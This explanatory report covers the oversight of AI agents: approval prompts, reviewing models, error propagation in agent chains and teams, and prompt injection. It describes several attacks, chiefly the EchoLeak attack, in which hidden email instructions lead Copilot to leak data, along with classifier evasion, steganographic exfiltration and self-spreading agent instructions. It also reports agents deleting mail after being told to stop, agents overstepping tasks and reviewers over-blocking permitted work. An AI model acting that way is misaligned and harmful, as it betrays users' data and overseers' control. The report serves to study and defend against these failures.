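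Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Measuring human involvement by counting logged keystrokes, messages or approvals could therefore overlook the most careful reviewers.

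### Where to place oversight

A person who approves every step can stop the first mistake before it does damage. If that person set the task, they may also know something that nobody wrote down, such as whose files are safe to delete. But the number of prompts drives users to switch them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, with some reports in both groups. The sample contains only cases with damage, so it can't be used to estimate how often auto-approval leads to damage.

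People would see far fewer prompts if they were asked only about irreversible or high-permission steps. If 0.8% of a firm's calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, someone who approved only those would see eight prompts per 1,000 calls. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. A sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, helps sort these actions with an authorisation check. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

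This approach depends on sorting the steps correctly. If each step is assessed separately, the rules would allow report.csv to be sent, because sending a file to an approved auditor is routine. Sorting by permission also misses cases where an agent does more than the user asked but stays inside the workspace it is allowed to use. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had experienced this.

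People may not want to do the sorting themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action, and another decided only on those a model referred to them. The third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

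The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, the second 53.9% and the third about 40%. People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so each one that ran did so because a person allowed it. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, most participants in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that many travellers would welcome.

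Reviewers have less work if they check only a sample of calls. Suppose agents make 100,000 calls a day, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer reads a random 1% after the fact. The chance that the day's sample includes at least one harmful call is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Over 30 days it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A reviewer who recognises harmful calls will therefore probably discover a recurring fault within a month, but the agents will make about 300 harmful calls in that time. Sampling therefore suits small, repeated errors better than rare and severe ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that people who review only aggregate performance can oversee a large system but learn of individual harm late. It recommends combining forms of oversight according to the stakes, with a person approving decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable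 people.

A person can also let the agent run and stay ready to interrupt. Anthropic favours this for experienced users and argues against laws that would require approval of every action. This approach lets people save their attention for moments that seem to need it, but they have to notice a problem while there is still time to act. Half of Claude Code's turns in the February study ended within about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes, so a supervisor may have little time to react or a lot to watch. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

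Interrupting agents also gets harder as they improve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies an old finding about automation, that people become less able to step in reliably as a system becomes more capable, because they lose practice on the rare, difficult cases where they are needed. With several agents, there is also more work to oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in well before any visible failure.

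### Letting a second model review

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most non-enterprise plans from 14 August 2026. The February figures on human involvement therefore come from a setup that many users no longer use.

Anthropic's engineering account describes auto mode, in which file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without review. Shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents go to a reviewing model. This model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it evaluates the action again with written reasoning. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot influence the review, and tool results, where an attacker might hide instructions. After three blocks in a row or twenty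 in a session, a person takes over.

Subagents need an extra check because one agent's instruction to another takes the place of a user's message in the second agent's context, so an action the user never requested can appear to have the user's permission. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before handing it over and reviews the subagent's actions when the subagent returns its results.

Codex has a similar feature that reviews only actions reaching outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the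 user would have faced 720 prompts.

Two groups of academic researchers tested such reviewers on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to delete old files that doesn't specify whose. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode in the spring. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex along with Qwen Code, a third coding agent. The published error rates vary enormously:

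| Reviewing model | Actions it should have blocked | Share it let through | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of Claude overstepping | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous requests, spring | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
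| Claude Code | Ambiguous requests, newer version | 54% | Yang and colleagues |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Ambiguous requests | 93% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen Code | Ambiguous requests | 80% | Yang and colleagues |

The type of action matters more than who ran the test, although the developers' own tests gave the low rates and the outside tests gave the high ones. A command that sends secrets to a stranger looks wrong to almost any reviewer, but a command that deletes a colleague's old files looks the same as one that deletes the user's own. Part of the 81% also arises because auto mode does not send file edits inside the project to its reviewing model, and these edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something.

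Blocking too much is also an error. Anthropic's pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary internal actions. On the ambiguous requests, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code blocked 37% of permitted actions, Codex blocked 10% and Qwen Code blocked 31%.

### Shared blind spots

A model that reviews an agent's tool calls may make the same mistakes as the agent. If both mistake a shared database for a test copy, the review won't catch the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, more strongly so for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the problems identified in two separate reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model did both and by 37–46% when different models did them. A second review therefore finds somewhat more new problems when a different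 model does it.

Models also judge their own work leniently. In one setting in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a monitor was five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a malicious hidden instruction if the patch was presented as its own. The effect was weaker when another model or a person had produced the action. Separating the reviewer from the agent's conversation, as Claude Code and Codex do, should reduce this leniency but does not remove errors that both models learned in training.

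The 17% in the table already includes any blind spot the agent and reviewer shared on the 52 actions, because both were Claude models and the mistakes were real. But the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test left out mistakes that neither people nor models noticed, so the true rate could be higher.

The ambiguous requests point to a different weakness, which is that reviewers often lack the rules they need. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in earlier tool results, so even the most capable reviewer could not have worked them out from the record. Stronger reviewing models did not help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the harder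 cases and the software treated each refusal as a block.

Stating the rule helped much more. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence on what the agent could change, such as files belonging to a named person, the share of forbidden actions that passed fell to 8% for Claude Code and to between 20% and 26% for the other two agents. Wrongful blocks also fell. When the agents then repeated all 128 tasks with the rules included, none of the three proposed a forbidden action. However, the rules came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user would rarely write such complete ones.

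Some errors remained even when the rule was stated. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible.

Having a person review commands alongside the model would help most if the two missed different things. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six that it had let through. Combining them would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A rested reviewer who knew which files belonged to whom might add much more, particularly on ambiguous requests, but the dangerous commands in the test looked dangerous, so they didn't test for that knowledge.

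## Experiments on chains and teams of models, and what tests of single models miss

A harmful tool call may result from an error that another model made several steps earlier, as in the invoice pipeline. How often this happens depends on how often each model makes errors and how those errors pass from one model to the next.

### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose each of four steps introduces an error in 5% of runs. If an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so 18.5% of runs have at least one error.

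Component tests can measure each step's 5% error rate, but not whether the steps' errors are independent. The share of four-step runs containing an error can range from 5%, if all the steps go wrong on the same difficult cases, to 20%, if no two steps ever go wrong on the same case. Some overlap is likely when the steps use similar models, which tend to make the same mistakes, or when they all rely on one faulty document.

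Errors can also disappear along the way. Suppose each later step corrects half of the wrong results it receives and spoils 5% of the right ones. After the second step, the share of wrong results is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.25%

If the steps correct some errors, the share of wrong outputs is 8.7% after four steps and never rises above 9.1%, however long the chain. If no step corrects anything, the share is 18.5% after four steps and approaches 100% as the chain grows. Testing each step on clean inputs can't show whether a firm's chain corrects errors.

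In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured the errors corrected and introduced in a chain of three models. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on the question with access to that answer, and a critic revised the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about programming, logic and general exam subjects. GPT-4o was wrong on 40.5% of the exam questions as planner, but the two chains it started gave a wrong final answer only 16% of the time.

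Barrak also compared simple chains, which passed on only the question and a one-letter answer, with structured chains, which had defined roles, a fixed format and a record of each model's answer. The structured chains were more accurate in 17 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in five, by at most 2.3 percentage points. The largest gain was 36.2 points, from 61.4% to 97.6%, when Claude filled all three roles on the programming questions.

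The handoffs probably didn't cause that gain. As planner, Claude answered 96% of the programming questions correctly before handing anything over, but only 53.5% when Barrak tested it alone. The model and questions were the same, so the difference presumably came from the instructions or the answer format. Testing a model alone can therefore give a misleading estimate even of that model's own performance in a pipeline, if its instructions there are different.

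The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model. They took about two seconds in light settings and 20–25 seconds in heavier ones. The best chain beat Gemini alone by only about one point.

### Estimating risk from what an agent received

An agent's answer may look equally confident whether it rests on a good message or a bad one. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to estimate each agent's risk of error from the messages it received as well as from its answer. For an agent with one sender, their estimator calculates

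log-odds of error = local score + (1 − *r*) × effect if the sender was right + *r* × effect if the sender was wrong

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where 0 means 50% and negative numbers mean less than 50%. The local score reflects signs of uncertainty in the agent's own answer, and *r* is the sender's estimated risk of error. The estimator learns the two effects from earlier runs, using the text of the exchange. The effect of a wrong sender can be negative, for instance if the agent seems to have spotted the mistake.

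In an invented example, an agent has a local score of −2, which alone would mean a 12% risk. The effect is −1 if the sender was right and 3 if the sender was wrong. With a sender risk of 10%, the log-odds are −2.6 and the agent's risk is 7%. With a sender risk of 50%, the log-odds are −1 and the agent's risk is 27%, although the agent's answer hasn't changed.

Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on four-agent systems answering maths, medical and general questions. They measured AUROC, the probability that the estimator assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Including the messages between agents raised the AUROC for the final agent by about 0.05 on average, compared with using the text of its answer without them. In simple chains, carrying risk estimates forward from step to step raised the average AUROC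 from 0.631 to 0.655.

The exchange between agents thus contains some information about errors that the final answer lacks. But in simple chains, the estimator still incorrectly ranks about a third of the pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer. It works only after the agent has answered, and the experiment used small models, with at most four billion parameters.

### What happens to a false figure

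A later model can correct an error only if some evidence of it remains. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied how a chain of agents loses that evidence. Their chain answered questions about companies' accounts. A researcher agent copied figures from official filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into a report of 300–500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent received only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer never saw the filings.

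Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's notes for 140 questions. They changed sums of money by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates from this that costs rose 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned.

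They then looked for the errors at each stage in two ways. GPT-4o picked out suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the figures in the text with the correct ones.

| Text examined | GPT-4o found the error | Program found the error | Either found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
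| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was already old, so newer models may do better. The best of the five models Singh and Pawar tried as judges found 87% of the errors in the researcher's notes. But a cost that is 15% too high can be plausible, and even an excellent judge can't tell it is wrong without checking the filing.

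Part of the decline may be harmless. In a later experiment without any checks, 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final report, and a judge can't flag a figure that isn't there. But a figure can disappear while a conclusion based on it remains.

Someone who reads the finished report sees the error but not the evidence that it is one. They see a plausible number, a trend that matches it and an explanation for the trend. Without the filing, a thousand readers are not much more likely to catch the error than one. A single person who compared the researcher's notes with the filing could correct the figure before the other agents used it, though in normal use nobody would read those notes. The number of readers still matters, because a false figure can do more damage in a report for a thousand investors than in a report for one. But using readership to decide what to check would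 here mean checking the finished report, where the error is hardest to find.

### Where to check, and what the check can do

Singh and Pawar then ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and put the comparison program at different points in it. With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures survived into the final report. With a check at the end, 58.4% did. When the program checked every handoff and passed corrections to the next agent, 16.2% survived.

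They concluded that the timing of a check matters more than its method. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the check at the end was exposure without review. It could not change the report, so it could hardly have lowered the survival rate. An end check that could correct figures might have done much better. The program also had the correct figures to compare against, which a real firm would first have to find.

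The three handoff checks also show how badly an assumption of independence can fail. Separately, they missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures. If their misses were independent, the share that got past all three would be

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The first check caught 75.4% of the false figures. The other two raised the total only to 76.9%, because they missed most of the figures that the first had missed. The remaining 23.1% got past all three.

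Judging only the finished text would have favoured the worse system. A model without access to the facts scored the reports for internal consistency. Reports from the chain with an end check averaged 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for the chain with handoff checks. But only 20.0% of the end-check reports were free of planted errors, compared with 68.6% of the handoff-check reports. The handoff-check reports scored lower partly because, in 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught a false figure, the next agent deleted the figure instead of correcting it.

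### Steps that pass separately and fail together

A pipeline can also break a rule even when every step stays within its own limits. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated office work with ten models. In one simulation, several service agents dealt with the same customer. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, and the company also capped the total per customer. Together the agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, without any attacker. Someone testing one agent's payments would miss the problem, as would a manager who approved each payment without seeing the running total.

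In another simulation, an agent passed a request for information to a specialist agent with wider access. Restricted information reached a person who wasn't entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have checked what that person was allowed to see but never did, and the first agent passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures. Some disclosures included employees' performance ratings.

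Changing the workflow's rules worked well in both simulations. When the software carried the requester's permissions along with the request, no restricted information leaked in 20 new runs. New controls on compensation kept the total under the cap in all 20 new runs. However, Ma and colleagues tested each change with only one model.

Safety filters that examine one subtask at a time can have the same weakness. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, describes a test of a planning model in 14 scenarios. In each one, the model received an ordinary-sounding business request and split it into three subtasks. Two filters that could block a subtask let all 42 through, but in ten scenarios the combined plan broke company policy. For example, a plan might collect personal data,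 reformat it and publish it outside the company without the required approval.

The sample is small, other models judged whether each plan broke policy, and Ahad and colleagues did not test a live business system. Some violations were also visible in the separate steps. Another model, asked to look for violations in single steps, reported at least one in each of the 14 scenarios, so a better component check might catch some of them. Ahad and colleagues recommend checking the whole plan before any agent starts work, and report that their checks caught all ten bad plans. That result is partly circular, because a plan counted among the ten only if their plan-checking model had flagged it. However, the model flagged none of the eight harmless plans in the comparison.

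A group's results can also change even when its members' average behaviour barely does. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two resources, and the group could complete all its jobs only if at least six chose A and at least two chose B. Giving each agent in a group a different random number hardly changed how often agents chose A overall (158 of 216 choices, compared with 160). But it varied the choices within groups, and nine of the 24 groups then completed every job. A test that measured only how often an agent chose A would have missed this improvement.

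### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Dividing a task among agents can also change how carefully they work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked that the program catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

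These goals conflict, so the agents had to choose between missing too many sepsis cases and overspending. The test set had 100 synthetic patient records, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

The teams' programs missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. With 28 sepsis patients, the 59-point gap means 16 or 17 more missed cases. Patients treated according to such a program would never see its code or the agents' messages.

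The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12–17 points. Neither a test of a single agent nor a test of the same team on a different task would have predicted these gaps.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. On average, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' did, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours.

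This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Sonnet had each run's outcome when it classified the agents' behaviour, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Letting all nine agents read one another's messages in a group chat did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't either, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements and one programmer became responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 points compared with an ordinary team. On the recommender task, a gap of 8 points remained for Opus 4.6.

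Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard. A hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases, but it would presumably want to choose that balance itself rather than have it change because several agents shared the programming work. The study covers only Claude models. In a further set of consulting tasks, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the others.

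### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams had a common task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user but had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared teams of these agents with a single agent that served every user, in 77 scenarios. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows are percentages of the best possible result, and the third is the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without another patient losing their appointment altogether.

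| What users shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for code changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases without a direct message channel, compared with 69.5% when they could message each other. Teams often failed even though one agent had all the facts by the end. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, this happened in 80% of the cases that the messaging Opus 5 teams missed.

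Timing mattered more when personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the single agent honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams did. In team runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that placed it 94–99% of the time, but was in that agent's context when it did so only 47–67% of the time. The agent honoured the request in 56–68% of runs when it was in context and 19–36% when it wasn't.

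Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with an authorisation check, a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages. Opus 5 succeeded in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without any change. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference to the group orders, although a lead agent did help teams that shared a computing budget. More reading helped with the group orders because the check made the right agent read the right message before it acted.

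### The case for testing the whole cascade, and the objections

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that evaluators should study the "cascade", the process by which the parts of an AI system affect one another. These parts include models, filters, databases and users' settings, and different companies may control them. In the paper's example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis. The system then files a formal report about a passing complaint, even though each part may have worked as intended.

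Neumann and Singh identify a gap between two common kinds of audit. Audits of a model or a single component leave out its interactions with the rest of the system, while audits of a finished application can reveal a bad result but often not which combination of parts caused it. An application audit may be enough to decide whether to use a product, but repairing the product or working out which company is responsible requires knowing how the parts produced the result.

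The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often audits miss cascades. Neumann and Singh also acknowledge three obstacles: each company usually sees only its own part of the system, the effects of different parts can be hard to separate, and the parts can change from one run to the next, especially when agents choose their own tools.

System tests also take a lot of computation and time. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens. Running every arrangement one after another takes about 370 hours. The number of possible systems grows quickly too. If a firm has five candidate models for each of four steps, it can test every model in every role with 20 component tests, but there are 5⁴ = 625 possible pipelines.

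The results of testing one pipeline may not apply to another, or even to the same one after an update. In the simulations by Ma and colleagues, no model was safest across all five kinds of failure, and the models' rankings on different failures were only weakly related. A firm that replaces one model may therefore solve one problem and create another. Thousands of firms can use the results of one test of a single model, at least until the developer changes the model.

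These objections rule out testing every possible pipeline, but a firm needs to test only the one it plans to use. Common failures show up quickly. If agents exceed a spending cap in 78% of runs, the chance of missing the problem in five runs is about 1 in 2,000. Rare failures take longer to find. A firm would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

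Planting errors lets testers study rarer failures with fewer test runs. On the earlier figures for the invoice pipeline, only 1 invoice in 2,000 leads to a bad payment, so an ordinary test would need 20,000 invoices to produce ten bad payments on average. If the tester puts a mistake in every note, 200 invoices are enough. A component test can then supply the first agent's error rate of 1 in 100. This method works only if the planted mistakes resemble real ones, since later agents might notice an absurd account number but accept one with two digits swapped.

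### What a system test should vary and measure

A tester should first compare the planned pipeline with a single agent doing the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues needed this comparison to detect the effect of dividing the work. The tester can then change one thing at a time, such as the number of agents, the model in a particular role or the information each agent receives. Working conditions also matter. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, service agents made larger payments and checked the customer's payment history less often when they were under stronger pressure to meet performance targets.

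The test should also introduce bad inputs at different handoffs, such as wrong figures, missing permissions and instructions planted by an attacker. For each one, the tester can vary where the checks are placed and what they can do. A fair comparison between an early check and a late one would let both correct the error, but Singh and Pawar's experiment did not do this.

The tester should mainly check what happened against the facts and the system-wide rules. For payments, that means adding up the ledger, and for a report, comparing its figures with the sources. The tester should separately record whether the pipeline completed its task, because a system that refuses every payment never exceeds a cap. Averages can hide very bad runs, so Srinivasan and colleagues also reported the 10th-percentile safety score, which only the worst tenth of runs fall below.

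Evaluations should count errors inside the pipeline separately from errors that leave it. In a simulation of a sales discount, Ma and colleagues found 96 cases where a handoff misstated the discount's status, and later steps caught 60 of them before they reached the customer. Counting all 96 as harm would exaggerate the damage, but checking only the customer's emails would miss how heavily the system depended on those later steps.

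For each review, the tester should record what evidence the reviewer had and what the reviewer could change. The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's chain could check a report for consistency but had no filing to compare it with. If the tester recorded only that a review took place, this one would be counted as protection against false figures.

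## EchoLeak, an attack that needed no reader

A false figure can pass through a chain of models by accident, but an attacker can also send a model instructions at a step that no person watches. In 2025, researchers showed that this could happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs.

Copilot answers questions using the emails, documents and chats that its user can open. It searches them, puts whatever seems relevant into the model's context and writes a reply. Anyone who can email an employee can therefore get text into that context.

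Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months working out how Copilot operated and found a flaw that it named EchoLeak. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, outlines the attack. The attacker sends an employee a harmless-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it or click on anything. If Copilot retrieves the email when the employee asks about something else, it follows the instructions, collects confidential information and sends it to the attacker. Copilot's reply doesn't reveal where the instructions came from.

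According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack could have leaked anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the patch that month, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports. Aim and Microsoft publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June.

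EchoLeak's entry in the public register of software flaws, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both scores are based on an easy attack over a network that requires no account and no action by the user. Microsoft's is higher because the company judged that the attack could also affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data.

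These scores rate potential harm. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, the register lists exploitation as "none", and Gruss knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer. EchoLeak therefore shows how unread output could cause serious harm, but refuting the strong version of the assumption requires a documented case of actual harm.

EchoLeak shows that counting readers would reveal little about how serious a leak is. A successful attack would have given Copilot's output one extra reader, the attacker, whether the stolen file was a lunch menu or a merger plan. More reading by employees probably wouldn't have helped, because the email looked harmless and Copilot's reply concealed the email's role. Organisations could have protected themselves without any human reading by setting Copilot to ignore external emails.

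### Why filters on displayed text miss prompt injection

EchoLeak is a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Such attacks work because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. Gruss compared such a model to a person who does everything he reads.

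Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, names three conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft but also makes the assistant less useful. For example, an assistant without access to outside emails can't summarise a complaint that a customer sends in.

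A filter on the text shown to users checks for content that would harm or mislead a reader, such as abuse or dangerous advice. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives as input, and the damage may come from a tool call or a request to another computer, even if the reply on the screen is polite and accurate. The register lists EchoLeak under a category of flaw that concerns unsafe "output used by a downstream component", which a filter on displayed text doesn't check.

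Filtering the input addresses the problem more directly. Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack evaded it. An attacker can keep rewording an email until it passes, so the classifier has to recognise every version.

Checking all the text that leaves a company has limits too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an experiment, TrojanStego, in which researchers trained models to hide a 32-bit secret in ordinary prose. The models transmitted it with 87% accuracy, and people could hardly tell the text from normal writing. But 32 bits is only about four characters, and the attacker would have to tamper with the model's training, which EchoLeak did not require.

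Some models resist injected instructions much better than others. The same survey reports tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which agents running on DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out login details in 37% of runs. The average for agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 was 4%. These figures include attempts that the tools prevented from succeeding.

A low success rate may still be too high if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each email has a 4% chance of working and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. The chance is lower if the model tends to resist all 50 for the same reason, and could be higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

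Fixing one flaw also doesn't remove the general weakness. In 2026, the security company Varonis found two more ways to steal data from Copilot with prompt injection, both using specially crafted links. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the one published in June, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the other, which Microsoft patched in August.

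### Instructions from a trusted agent

In a chain of agents, one agent may rewrite the attacker's text before it reaches the agent with the most power. Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice pipeline a bill stating that a supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has verified the new account. The first agent records "new account, verified by finance" in its notes. The third agent, which instructs the bank, receives a statement from one of the firm's own agents instead of the bill, so it has little reason to doubt the claim.

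Security researchers call the third agent a "confused deputy" because someone without the agent's legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority. Telling the agent to distrust outsiders doesn't help much if the message appears to come from inside.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how often attacks through agents' messages succeeded against three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. In the main test, a malicious web page got the teams to run harmful code in 45–64% of trials, averaged across models. The rate was 100% for some combinations of model and framework. Ordinary prompt injections against the same frameworks succeeded in 0–1% of trials.

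Agent teams running on GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when the user asked for it directly, but they ran it in 58–90% of trials, depending on the framework, when the request came through the agents' own messages. A tester who tried only direct requests and known injections would have concluded that these teams were safe.

The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may resist the attacks better. The comparison between attacks is more informative than the success rates, because the attacks were run on the same models and frameworks and differed only in the route the request took.

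Hostile instructions can also persist and spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes AgentWorm, an isolated-network experiment with OpenClaw, a widely available agent framework. A single message could make an agent store the attacker's instructions, follow them after a restart and pass them to other agents. The full attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials.

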